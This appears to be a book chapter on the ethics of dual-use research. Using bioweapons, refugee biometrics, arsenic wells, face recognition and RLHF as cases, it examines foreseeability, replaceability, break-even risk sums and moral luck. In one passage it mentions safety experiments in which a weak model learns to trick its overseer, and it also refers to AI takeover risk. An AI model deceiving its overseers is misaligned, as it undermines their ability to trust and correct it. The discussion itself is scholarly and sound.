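### What life scientists think about misuse

If negligence means missing what a reasonable researcher would notice, it helps to know what researchers do notice. *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, by Engel-Glatter and Ienca, draws on interviews that Engel-Glatter conducted with 19 life scientists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, soon after the bird flu papers came out. They ranged from doctoral students to full professors and worked in microbiology, virology or cell biology. Each interview lasted about an hour and included questions about the mousepox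 and bird flu experiments.

All 19 scientists knew about the debate over misuse, but almost none had considered whether anyone could misuse their own work. They said that their microbes were not very dangerous or did not infect people, or that they were only studying how microbes behave. Some of these reasons were fair, since none of their projects met the US biosecurity board's definition of worrying research. But mousepox, one of the cases they had just discussed, does not infect people either. One scientist recognised during the interview that their work could be misused.

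Most did not think individual scientists were responsible for later misuse. One compared them to the inventors of cars, who are not to blame for road deaths. Another said that if something went wrong, "it would clearly be my responsibility".

Earlier studies summarised by Engel-Glatter and Ienca found even less awareness. In a study published in 2005, mostly at British institutions, most researchers did not see biological weapons as a substantial threat or think that advances in biology contributed to it. In a 2009 survey by the US National Research Council, most respondents did not think their own research could be misused, even when it fell into a category that an expert committee had listed as concerning.

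Nineteen volunteers in one country can't represent a profession, and the bird flu controversy had probably made them more aware than usual. Still, all of them had thought about laboratory accidents, which Swiss law regulates strictly, while none reported any training on misuse. They seem to have been able to think about danger when someone required them to.

A young researcher whose teachers and employers never mentioned misuse has a better excuse than one who ignored a course on it. But overlooking a risk isn't reasonable just because everyone else overlooked it too. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to take an obvious precaution.

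Scientists who look for possible misuses of their work may also misjudge them. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) reject the idea that science is too valuable for researchers to spend time on such questions. But they argue that scientists' biases and limited knowledge make them likely to get the analysis wrong, so they should share the task with people better placed to do it. A virologist may know very little about what terrorists want. If so, her duty is mainly to notice that her work might be misused and consult someone who can assess the risk, more than to predict an attack herself.

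### Five criteria for preventable harm

The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and her colleagues at Uppsala University tried to work out which duties are reasonable. In *Taking due care* (2008), they suggest that life scientists are obliged to prevent a harm only if it meets five criteria:

- It falls within their professional responsibility.
- They have the professional ability to prevent it.
- They could reasonably foresee it.
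- It is out of proportion to the benefits of the work.
- Nobody could bring it about more easily by other means.

They then consider six duties that others had proposed and reject two, preventing bioterrorism and responding to it, as beyond scientists' responsibility. They think it more reasonable to ask scientists, under certain conditions, to consider how their research could do harm, to protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and to report suspicious activities. They don't endorse a general duty to withhold sensitive findings, but according to The Ethics Blog, Kuhlau later argued in a doctoral thesis that researchers should be ready to limit what they share on occasion.

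The duty to consider harm has to come before the other duties, because a researcher can't tell whether a misuse meets the five criteria until she has thought about it. She therefore can't use the criteria to show that she had no duty to consider that misuse.

*Taking due care* concludes that scientists should prevent harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable", which seems too narrow. An experiment with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people will almost certainly kill nobody, but its expected death toll is 1,000. Douglas requires only that a severe harm be plausible. Williams-Jones similarly thinks precautions should grow with the risk, but warns that too much caution can stifle research. A researcher should need much less evidence to start worrying about causing a pandemic than about releasing an embarrassing chatbot.

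### Who had warned of what

Whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable depends partly on whether anyone had foreseen it. In 2015 the charity Oxfam stopped using biometrics in its aid work because it was unsure of the risks. In November 2018 Rohingya refugees went on strike over their new identity cards, partly because they feared their data would reach Myanmar. In chemistry, a 2012 book edited by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker discussed how the methods drug companies use to screen large numbers of compounds could also help someone find poisons.

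| Work | Who warned | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Habryka | It would remove an obstacle to selling AI | From about 2021, after the early research but before ChatGPT |
| RLHF | The InstructGPT researchers | Models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse | 2022, months before ChatGPT |
| Face datasets | Georgetown researchers | Half of American adults were already in police face databases | 2016, before the first audit |
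| Face datasets | Hassein | Police would use better recognition against Black people | 2017, before the first audit came out |
| Refugee biometrics | Oxfam | The risks of collecting biometrics were unclear | 2015, three years before the joint registration |
| Refugee biometrics | Rohingya refugees | Their data could reach Myanmar | 2018, months after the registration began |
| Toxicity model | Tucker's book | Drug screening could help find poisons | 2012, eight years before the Swiss invitation |
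| Toxicity model | The Swiss conference organisers | They asked how someone might misuse the software | 2020, after years of building models |

Someone who already knows what went wrong can nearly always find an early warning, so the list makes the harms look more predictable than they were. A warning counts for more if it was specific and reached people who could still act on it.

The refugee case meets Kuhlau's criteria best. UNHCR exists to protect refugees, and it could have registered people for aid without letting Bangladesh use the same records for returns, so it could have avoided the harm without denying refugees food. Myanmar would have struggled to get such detailed records another way. The danger was foreseeable even without an outside warning, because Bangladesh and Myanmar had agreed on returns in November 2017, before the joint registration began. UNHCR's own policy called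 for an assessment of the risks to refugees' data, and Human Rights Watch reported that the agency had not carried out a full one. The officials who designed the process therefore fell short of their agency's own standard. The engineers who built the fingerprint system may have known nothing about the talks.

Police misuse of face recognition was foreseeable by 2017, and Buolamwini knew the technology better than almost anyone. But she and Gebru had no power over what police forces bought, and the forces had other suppliers. A company collecting diverse faces for a product it planned to sell to police had much more control and is much harder to excuse.

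The early RLHF researchers could foresee that companies would want a cheap way to make models more useful, because low cost was one of their aims. They had also taken on the safety of AI as their professional responsibility, so they couldn't say its effects weren't their concern. Whether they had to prevent the harm depends mostly on the fourth and fifth criteria. People still disagree about whether the acceleration outweighed the benefits, and a censor could get much of what it wanted without RLHF by training a model on censored answers.

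The toxicity model probably fails the fifth criterion, since a government that wants chemical weapons can use ones that already work. So Ekins and Urbina may have had no duty to prevent that harm, but they did have a duty to think about it, which would have taken an afternoon. Tucker's book shows that the idea was available, but he wrote for people who worry about weapons, and nothing suggests that designers of drug software were reading him. Ekins and Urbina's ignorance was a small fault, and much of it belongs to their field, where no one had asked the question.

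### Arsenic in Bangladesh

A court considered a similar question after geologists failed to look for arsenic in Bangladesh's water. From the 1970s, UNICEF and other agencies had paid for shallow wells so that villagers could stop drinking from ponds full of bacteria. There are more than four million of these wells, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Child deaths fell, but many wells drew water containing natural arsenic, which has no taste or smell and can cause cancer in people who drink it for years. Between 35 million and 77 million people were at risk.

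*Arsenic victims get legal aid to sue scientists* (Pearce, 2001) reports that the British Geological Survey sampled water from 150 wells in 1992. The British government had paid for the work as part of an irrigation project. *Toxic torts* (Atkins, Hassan and Dunn) reports that the geologists tested for 31 trace elements, and that one aim was to understand elements that might be toxic to living things. They did not test for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with arsenic poisoning, sued the survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), alleging that the geologists had been negligent.

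Both sides had reasonable arguments about what the geologists could have known. NERC argued that no reasonably experienced researcher would have tested for arsenic there without a special reason, and the survey told Brahic that few people knew of arsenic in that kind of river plain until a 1995 meeting in Kolkata. But the World Health Organization's guidelines already listed arsenic as a hazard in drinking water. *Ensuring safe drinking water in Bangladesh* (2006) recounts that a doctor in Kolkata linked skin disease in neighbouring West Bengal to arsenic in shallow wells in the early 1980s. West Bengal and Bangladesh share a geological basin. *Groundwater Arsenic Contamination Situation in West-Bengal, India* describes two reports from 1991 that identified hundreds of patients and warned the government of imminent danger.

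The case never went to trial. The courts decided only whether Sutradhar had a real chance of winning. A High Court judge thought he might, but the Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one, and in July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled against him. Thompsons' *hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning* explains that NERC owed him a legal duty of care only if the harm was foreseeable, the two sides had a close enough relationship (proximity), and it was fair to impose the duty. The judges found nothing close to proximity. The geologists had no part in the drinking-water programme, nobody had asked them whether the water was safe, and in their report they listed what they had tested for without claiming the water was safe. Lord Hoffmann said that expert knowledge does not by itself create "a duty to the whole world".

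The judges decided whom the geologists could be made to compensate. Because they found no duty of care, they did not have to decide whether the geologists had been careless, although *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* records their view that it would have been very hard to prove negligence against the accepted opinion of the time. Alan Thorpe, NERC's chief executive, therefore went too far when he said the ruling confirmed that "scientists cannot be held responsible for the research they decide not to do", as quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Arsenic-poisoning lawsuit rejected by Britain* (2006).

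Courts also have reasons unrelated to blame for limiting lawsuits. Clarke (2001) reported fears that the threat of legal action would deter scientists from working on aid projects. If those fears are right, it may be wise to protect scientists from being sued, even those who were thoroughly careless. The law also distinguishes acts from failures to act more sharply than most moral views do. A passing geologist who says nothing about a poisoned well may owe its users no money and still have behaved badly.

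Atkins and colleagues object to the idea of proximity, because aid passes through so many organisations that hardly anyone in the chain is legally close to the people who drink the water. Lord Justice Clarke, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought the relationship might be close enough to deserve a trial. He relied partly on a consultant's evidence that Bangladesh's government depended heavily on foreign organisations for data. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a legal commentary on that ruling, says the authorities reasonably and foreseeably took the report to mean that the water was safe.

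Clarke also pointed out that the geologists could have written that they had not checked for every poison, including arsenic, which would have been much easier than running another test. They knew that elements in the water could be toxic and that people were drinking from wells like these, so omitting the disclaimer is easier to criticise than omitting the test. It was still a modest failing in a survey meant for irrigation. The agencies that sank wells for drinking had a far stronger duty to find out what was in the water, but UNICEF, one of those agencies, has legal immunity as part of the United Nations.

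## Is it a defence that the work did more good than harm, or that others would have done it?

A researcher who foresaw that people might misuse her work can't plead ignorance, but she can argue that the work did more good than harm, or that someone else would have done the same work anyway (the replaceability claim). People often make both arguments at once, but if someone else would have done the work, she can't take full credit for its benefits.

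### George and the keener rival

The best-known case about replaceability comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he criticises the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and can't find work. The strain on the family is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

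George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research faster. The older man is offering to help George partly because this rival alarms him.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong. Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for harms they fail to prevent as for harms they cause, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. He objects that this leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". If George has to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which choice does the most good, his decisions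 are hardly his own. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

Williams thinks totals sometimes matter. In his other example, a soldier is about to shoot 20 prisoners, and his captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots the other. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though not obviously right. The prisoners stand in front of Jim and beg him to accept. George, in contrast, would only slow a weapons programme by some unknown amount.

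People also apply the older chemist's argument to AI. They say that if alignment researchers refuse money from the US Department of War, the department will build AI systems anyway, and those systems will be less reliable. That may be true, but a more reliable weapon is also more useful, so the researchers might be helping to expand the arsenal as well as making it safer.

Most safety researchers are not in George's position, because they believe in their work. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to keep AI under control and quits because a government might misuse her methods has also let other people's plans decide what she does. Williams's appeal to integrity could therefore support her carrying on, just as it supports George's refusal. But it wouldn't justify ignoring the misuse, because she still has to decide what her convictions require.

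### Does one person make a difference?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover takes the older chemist's argument more seriously. His 1975 paper appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), which means "It makes no difference whether I act one way or another". Glover notes that a hired killer could also argue that someone else can always be found to take the job, and hardly anyone would accept that defence. But Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply reject the argument. He looks for consequences that the scientist may have overlooked.

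A scientist with a conscience who turns down weapons research may look for something more useful to do, while the person who takes the job instead might not have done so. Her refusal may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues who know her. If she takes the job and deliberately works slowly, she will have to deceive people for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of her life.

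Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's choice influences other people's choices, which influence still more. A small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more votes. Something similar could happen when respected researchers join an AI company or refuse to. The leaders of a field are therefore the least able to claim that their choices make no difference.

Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do less harm by taking the weapons job, and Glover accepts that conclusion. He suspects that people resist it because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. They can admire someone for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake.

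A person's contribution to a harm can make a difference even if it is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit still takes 100 beans, or one lunch.

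A researcher who adds one more collection of photographs to a face-recognition system may be like one of many bandits who each take a single bean from every bowl. Her improvement may be too small to measure, but many such improvements can make the system much better at finding people. Her position is different if the system already works as well as it ever will, because her photographs then change nothing.

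### What several people do together

The defence that others would have done it seems to excuse everyone when several people do the same harmful thing. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that each man acts wrongly because of what they do together, the same principle he applied to his thousand torturers. To exclude bystanders, he limited the group to the fewest people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

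Parfit's principle applies to two laboratories that publish the same dangerous method in the same week. Neither can excuse itself by pointing out that the other published it too. But the principle doesn't clearly apply to George, because it concerns acts that people perform together, and his rival hasn't done anything yet. The older chemist is only predicting what the rival would do.

Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988) that "the mistake was mine" and that there was never any need to appeal to what people do together. He now thought that the two shooters acted wrongly as a pair but that neither acted wrongly individually, in the sense of failing to do what he should have done if he had known all the facts. He treated blame as a separate question. If neither man knew about the other, both were attempting murder, and it would not be unjust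 to punish each as a murderer. If they had planned it together, each had made it more likely that the other would shoot. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Petersson defends a version of Parfit's earlier principle but denies that merely taking part in something has moral weight of its own.

Parfit's draft also suggests a practical test. If holding back has no downside, and there is any chance that enough others will do the same, a researcher should hold back, because doing so might help prevent the harm. If it does have a downside, such as leaving the work to less careful people, she has to estimate how likely the others are to join her, and she can try to make that more likely. When the bird flu researchers agreed to pause their work in 2012, none had to worry that the others would take advantage of the pause.

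### If RLHF was inevitable

In the 2023 debate about RLHF, another participant told Christiano that he couldn't claim credit for its benefits if someone else would have developed it anyway, because his work would then have made no difference. But if nobody else would have developed it, the participant argued, Christiano was responsible for its effect on the speed of AI development. Habryka added that people had earlier defended their work on RLHF by saying that it might not happen without them.

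Christiano replied that it matters when and how people do something, even if it is bound to happen eventually. He thought that changing when and how things happen was the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. If RLHF was not inevitable, he argued, the critic still had to weigh its harm against its benefits before concluding that it had done more harm than good. He later told Patel that his work on RLHF had been "mostly a case of acceleration", because he had expected someone to develop it at some point.

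This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it weakens inevitability as a defence. If Christiano counts starting safety research a few months early as a benefit, he must also count bringing dangerous AI forward by a few days as a harm.

He can still argue that, without him, others were more likely to have caused the harm than to have produced the benefit. Companies had a commercial reason to develop RLHF, so they would soon have made their products more useful without him. They had less reason to study how the method might eventually fail. He also wanted to steer developers towards a flexible method that let them change what they were rewarding, instead of a collection of quick fixes. If they would otherwise have settled on something worse, steering them was a benefit, even though some way of improving chatbots was inevitable.

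How large these benefits were is less clear, since much of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models anyway.

### A break-even sum

To decide whether safety work did more good than harm, one has to compare the risk it removed with the risk it added by speeding up AI. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by $v$ percentage points, because people would have longer to prepare. If a project brings powerful AI forward by $d$ days, and each day matters equally, then the added risk is

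$$\text{added risk} = v \times \frac{d}{365}$$

If $v$ is 2 and $d$ is 5, the added risk is $2 \times 5/365$, or about 0.027 percentage points. The research has to reduce the risk by more than that to do more good than harm. These numbers are invented, although five days is close to Christiano's guess about his own work.

An increase of 0.027 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people on Earth amounts to an expected loss of about 2.2 million lives. Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear engineers, who shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. "It was only a few days" is therefore not much of a defence by itself. By the same reasoning, a project that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be very valuable, even though nobody could ever measure the improvement.

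The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Risk reduction from a year's delay | How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Risk reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 days | 0.007 points |
| 2 points | 5 days | 0.027 points |
| 10 points | 5 days | 0.14 points |
| 2 points | 16 weeks | 0.61 points |
| 10 points | 16 weeks | 3.1 points |

Sixteen weeks is the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, which many people worked on. The figure in the bottom row is almost 450 times the one in the top row, and it would be hard to prove any of these inputs unreasonable.

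Later effects can even determine whether a project that speeds up AI adds risk or reduces it. Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, perhaps half to two-thirds of that delay would be lost later, because researchers would catch up on the easier discoveries. If this also works in reverse, a project that speeds up AI by five days now will slow it by about three days later. He also thought that later time was more valuable, because people would know more and be readier to act. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, and half of the five days comes back, the project adds no risk. If two-thirds comes back, it slightly reduces the risk. Christiano didn't think these effects were large enough to make faster progress good overall.

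Replaceability has to be counted for both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a new safety method reduces the risk by 0.1 points compared with nobody ever finding it. If other people would have achieved 80% of that reduction anyway, the researcher has added only 0.02 points. That is less than the 0.027 points that five days of acceleration adds to the risk, so her work has done slightly more harm than good. She would be cheating if she counted only the acceleration that wouldn't have happened without her but claimed the method's entire benefit.

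Doing more good than harm isn't enough if she could have done better. Suppose another project reduces the risk by 0.05 points but adds 0.027 through acceleration, for a net reduction of 0.023. If she could have spent the same years on theory that reduced the risk by 0.04 points without speeding anything up, she should probably have done that. Lipsitch and Galvani made a similar argument about bird flu, saying that safer research would be more useful.

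The sum also counts only catastrophe. Christiano told Patel that someone who thought AI was bad overall, even without the risk of a takeover, could easily see alignment research as doing more harm than good. He was more favourable because he expected the research to reduce the risk of a takeover significantly before it had sped up AI by a year. With the invented figure of 2 points per year, a year's speed-up would be worthwhile only if the research reduced the risk by more than 2 points.

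### Researchers judging their own work

Researchers usually have to choose these inputs themselves, and they may want a particular answer. Christiano has said that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work because they are attached to it. He also pointed out that the people least worried about a risky project are the most likely to do it. He thought outside oversight was reasonable for both reasons.

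A critic compared some AI safety experiments to making viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that many of these experiments were harmless, such as letting a weak model learn to trick a weak overseer. But he accepted that training a model on tasks close to a dangerous ability, to see how easily it could learn that ability, carried real risks that had to be weighed against the benefits.

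When several teams of honest researchers can each decide whether to do a harmful project, it is more likely to be done, because only one team has to misjudge it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten teams independently consider a project that would do slightly more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth doing. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

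The team that does the project can also say in its defence that if it had held back, there would still have been a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine teams would make the same mistake. Every team could correctly say this about the rest, but that doesn't make the project a good idea. A team that learns that the others considered the same project and turned it down has a good reason to recheck its calculations.

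Critics can also be biased, especially if they have spent years warning about a method. An outside reviewer should therefore ask both sides for their assumptions before hearing their conclusions. If the two sides disagree mainly about how valuable a year's delay would be, more detail about the project will not settle the argument.

### Foreseeing harm without intending it

Some philosophers would object to judging a researcher by totals, because it matters whether she intended the harm or merely foresaw it. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the thirteenth century, is the best-known attempt to work this out. In its usual form, someone may do something that has a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

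- The act isn't wrong in itself.
- She intends the good effect and not the bad one, even if she foresees both.
- The bad effect isn't her means of achieving the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. He may be justified if the factory is important enough. A pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrendering is not justified, because he is using their deaths as a means.

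Suppose a researcher publishes a way to make chatbots follow their developers' rules. She wants to stop chatbots from encouraging vulnerable people to hurt themselves, but she expects that at least one government will use her method for censorship. Publishing a paper isn't wrong in itself, she doesn't want anyone to censor anything, and her plan would work just as well if no censor ever read the paper. She therefore meets the doctrine's first three conditions, but she still has to weigh the good she expects against the harm to decide whether she meets the last.

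The objection to using people as a means rules out some plans even when they seem likely to do more good than harm. A researcher might release a dangerous model in the hope that a small disaster would persuade governments to regulate AI. She would be using the victims as a means, even if the regulation later saved more people. Ekins and Urbina's demonstration was different because they hoped to alarm people with a list of molecules, and nobody had to be poisoned for the warning to work.

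RLHF is a harder case, because its commercial appeal was part of how it was supposed to make AI safer. The researchers could reply that they only needed companies to use the method, and that it would have protected users just as well if investors had ignored it. This seems right, but companies' use of the method was so closely connected to investors' interest in it that it would be odd for the difference to matter much.

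The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if this requires some sacrifice. On a similar view, if a researcher could protect people by leaving a few details out of a paper, she can't justify including those details just because they will win her more citations.

A consequentialist such as Glover would say that intentions help us judge people but don't make their acts right or wrong. Even if he is right, intentions matter to blame, because blame is a judgement about a person. A researcher who regretted that a censor might use her method is easier to defend than one who hoped to sell it to him.

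### People who bear the harm without sharing the gain

A favourable total can also obscure who is harmed. Suppose better face recognition makes life slightly easier for a million phone users and helps a government track down a thousand members of a persecuted minority. If each phone user gains one unit of well-being and each member of the minority loses 500, the gains total 1,000,000 units and the losses 500,000. A member of the minority could accept this arithmetic and still object to losing her freedom so that strangers can unlock their phones more easily.

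In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his essay, Williams imagines a small minority that does no particular harm but that a prejudiced majority can't stand. If enough people find the minority unpleasant, a utilitarian calculation might favour removing it. A utilitarian could avoid this conclusion by refusing to count feelings that come from prejudice, but would still have to count the phone users' wishes, because there is nothing wrong with wanting a phone that works.

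Other philosophers, notably T. M. Scanlon, compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding up their gains. On this approach, the minority member's objection to being hunted is far more serious than any phone user's objection to typing in a passcode, however many phone users there are. But the approach could rule out nearly every useful technology, because nearly every one seriously harms somebody. People accept the risks of roads partly because most of them use roads and run similar risks. Someone who lives under close police surveillance doesn't have that reason to accept the risks of better phones, because most people who enjoy the phones don't run similar risks.

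This is why a total can't answer Hassein's objection to more accurate face recognition, which was about who would use it on whom.

The Rohingya refugees were in a different position, because the people who risked having their data sent to Myanmar also received the aid. If they had understood the risk and agreed to it, UNHCR could have cited their consent as part of its defence. But many apparently didn't know where their data was going, and the value of the aid can't make up for that.

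The same objection is weaker when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone. A woman in an authoritarian country who has never used a chatbot might have to live with AI censorship that alignment research made possible, but she would also benefit if that research made a catastrophe less likely. Whether that is enough depends on how much safer the research has made her, and researchers can't just assume the answer is "a lot".

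### Justified, or wrong but excused

A researcher whose work was the best available option has a justification. If it wasn't, her only possible defence is an excuse based on what she knew or the pressure she was under.

Parfit's draft has an example that helps separate these defences. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one gate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft but none if they are in the second. Closing another would do the reverse. Closing a third would save nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they would certainly choose another if they knew where the miners were. Their choice is right given the evidence, and they don't need to apologise for the miner who dies.

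A safety researcher who made a careful estimate can say the same. If her inputs were reasonable at the time and she compared the project with the alternatives, she was justified in going ahead, even if later evidence shows another project would have been better. Someone who judges acts only by their actual results might call her choice wrong but excused, and on either view it would be unfair to blame her.

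A researcher can't justify her work by pointing to an estimate she had no good reason to believe. Parfit holds that unreasonable beliefs don't justify what people do, so she acted wrongly if she picked a low figure for acceleration because she wanted to publish. If she was a student whose supervisor supplied the figure and discouraged questions, she may have a partial excuse, but it wouldn't cover the supervisor.

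Knowing that someone else would do the same work doesn't excuse a researcher, because it makes her no less informed or free to refuse. Her replaceability may help to show that her choice left nobody worse off, but that is a justification, and it requires good evidence about who would have replaced her and when.

George does have a possible excuse. If taking the weapons job is wrong, his poor health and his children's distress are reasons to blame him less. His rival, who has other options and is keen to start, doesn't have this excuse, even though he too could point out that someone else would have taken the job.

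## Should blame depend on how things turned out?

Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Ruth, each publish a way to make chatbots follow their developers' rules more reliably. They spend the same amount of time thinking about misuse and leave out the same sensitive details, so their papers are equally risky. A security ministry happens to find Ruth's paper first and uses her method to build a chatbot that reports people who criticise the government. Several of the people it reports go to prison, while nobody ever misuses Nadia's paper.

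Many people would blame Ruth more than Nadia, even though the only difference between them is which paper an official happened to read. Philosophers call it moral luck when someone's moral standing actually depends on things they couldn't control.

### Judging people only for what they control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the Control Principle, which seems to rule out basing blame on how things turned out. According to this principle, we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. Two people therefore deserve the same judgement if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel begins with Kant's version of the idea, that a good will would sparkle like a jewel even if it never achieved anything. Nagel adds that Kant would presumably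 have said the same about a bad will.

The principle is easy to accept if Nadia and Ruth took all reasonable care, because then neither is to blame for anything. It is harder to accept if they share a small fault. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Moral Luck*, Nagel imagines a truck driver who runs over a child. The driver will feel terrible even if he did nothing wrong, but he has reason to reproach himself if he had neglected to have his brakes checked. Many drivers neglect their brakes in the same way and never hit anyone. Suppose Nadia and Ruth both skipped an outside security review that their institute recommends. Nadia's lapse now seems minor, but Ruth's seems serious because it may have helped put people in prison.

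Nagel thought luck affected much more than results. He described four kinds:

- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, as with Nadia and Ruth.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have lived harmlessly if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in what kind of person someone is. A researcher's upbringing may have made her timid about questioning a supervisor.
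- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what someone does, which is essentially the problem of free will.

If luck in any of these forms rules out blame, we can blame people for hardly anything. Nagel thought the area of "genuine agency" would shrink to a point. Anyone who uses the Control Principle to defend Ruth therefore has to explain why it doesn't also excuse the official who built the chatbot, since he didn't choose his upbringing or his government.

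### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Bernard Williams, who devised the example of George and his keener rival, wrote about moral luck at about the same time as Nagel. In his essay, which the website The Information Philosopher reproduces, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even a passenger in his cab. He calls this feeling agent-regret, a person's regret at having caused harm, even without fault.

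Agent-regret differs from guilt because the driver need not think he did anything wrong. It also differs from ordinary regret, which anyone who heard about the accident could feel. His friends will rightly try to persuade him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams says they would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. He may also want to compensate for the harm in some way. But wanting to pay isn't always a sign of agent-regret, since someone can pay for damage simply because it would be unfair to make the victim pay.

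If Ruth took all reasonable care, she has good reason to feel agent-regret but no reason to feel guilty. Nadia has no reason to feel either. Ruth's connection to the harm is less direct than the driver's, because a ministry chose to imprison people and nobody chose to put a child in front of the lorry. But Williams thought people could feel agent-regret for almost anything they caused by acting intentionally, and publishing the paper was intentional.

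Williams also argued that luck can affect whether a choice was justified at all. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people who depend on him to develop his art. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams thinks only success could justify his choice. Even if he succeeds, the people he abandoned might have good reason to reproach him. If an injury stops him from painting, he will never find out whether he was wrong, because only his failure as a painter would show that.

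Christiano's early work on RLHF was a similar gamble, since he hoped a simple method would lead to deeper ones. If the deeper methods turn out not to work, the project will have failed at what it set out to do. If a war closes the laboratories first, nobody will know whether they would have worked. Judging the gamble by its result may describe how Christiano could come to see his own choice, but it's a poor way to decide whether to blame him, because he had to choose in 2017, using what he knew then.

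### To blame for more, or more to blame?

Michael Zimmerman, whose strict view of ignorance would excuse almost everyone, answers the puzzle about Nadia and Ruth by distinguishing the scope of someone's responsibility (how many things they are responsible for) from its degree (how responsible they are). He holds that luck can change the scope but not the degree.

In *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, Rik Peels imagines that he and Tom both shoot at a target, knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One girl runs out of the bushes and Peels's bullet kills her, while Tom's hits only the target. Both men are to blame for taking the risk, and Peels is also to blame for killing the girl. But they are equally blameworthy, because they took the same risk. Likewise, if Nadia and Ruth both skipped the security review, they are equally blameworthy, even though Ruth is to blame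 for more things.

This fits Heather Douglas's view, in Upworthy Science, that scientists can be to blame both for negligence and for misuse that was easy to foresee. A negligent scientist is to blame for her negligence even if her work is never misused, and she would also be to blame for any later misuse.

Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to circumstances. He thinks someone who would freely have collaborated with the Nazis, but never had the chance, is as blameworthy as someone who did, even though there is nothing he is to blame for. On this view, a historian who would have skipped the security review if she had been a computer scientist is as blameworthy as Nadia and Ruth. The philosopher Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if a tyrant took over, but it seems wrong to judge her as harshly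 as a real collaborator.

### What a bad outcome can reveal

Another answer is that an outcome is evidence of how much blame someone deserves but doesn't change that amount. We rarely know how careful a researcher was. If someone misuses her work, that may be a sign that she was careless.

To see how strong this evidence can be, suppose half of the researchers in a field are careful and half are careless. People misuse 1% of the careful researchers' papers and 3% of the careless ones'. If all we know about a paper is that someone misused it, the chance that its author was careless rises from 50% to 75%:

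$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.03}{0.5 \times 0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.75$$

If nobody has misused the paper, the chance falls only to about 49.5%. So a bad outcome can be a good reason to investigate a researcher, but the lack of one is only very weak evidence in her favour.

But we already know that Nadia and Ruth were equally careful, so we learn nothing more about them from the outcome. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made this point about two equally negligent drivers, Bert, who kills someone, and Carol, who doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that once she knows how luck affected them, she can't find it in herself to be more indignant with Bert than with Carol.

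### Outcomes that change blame

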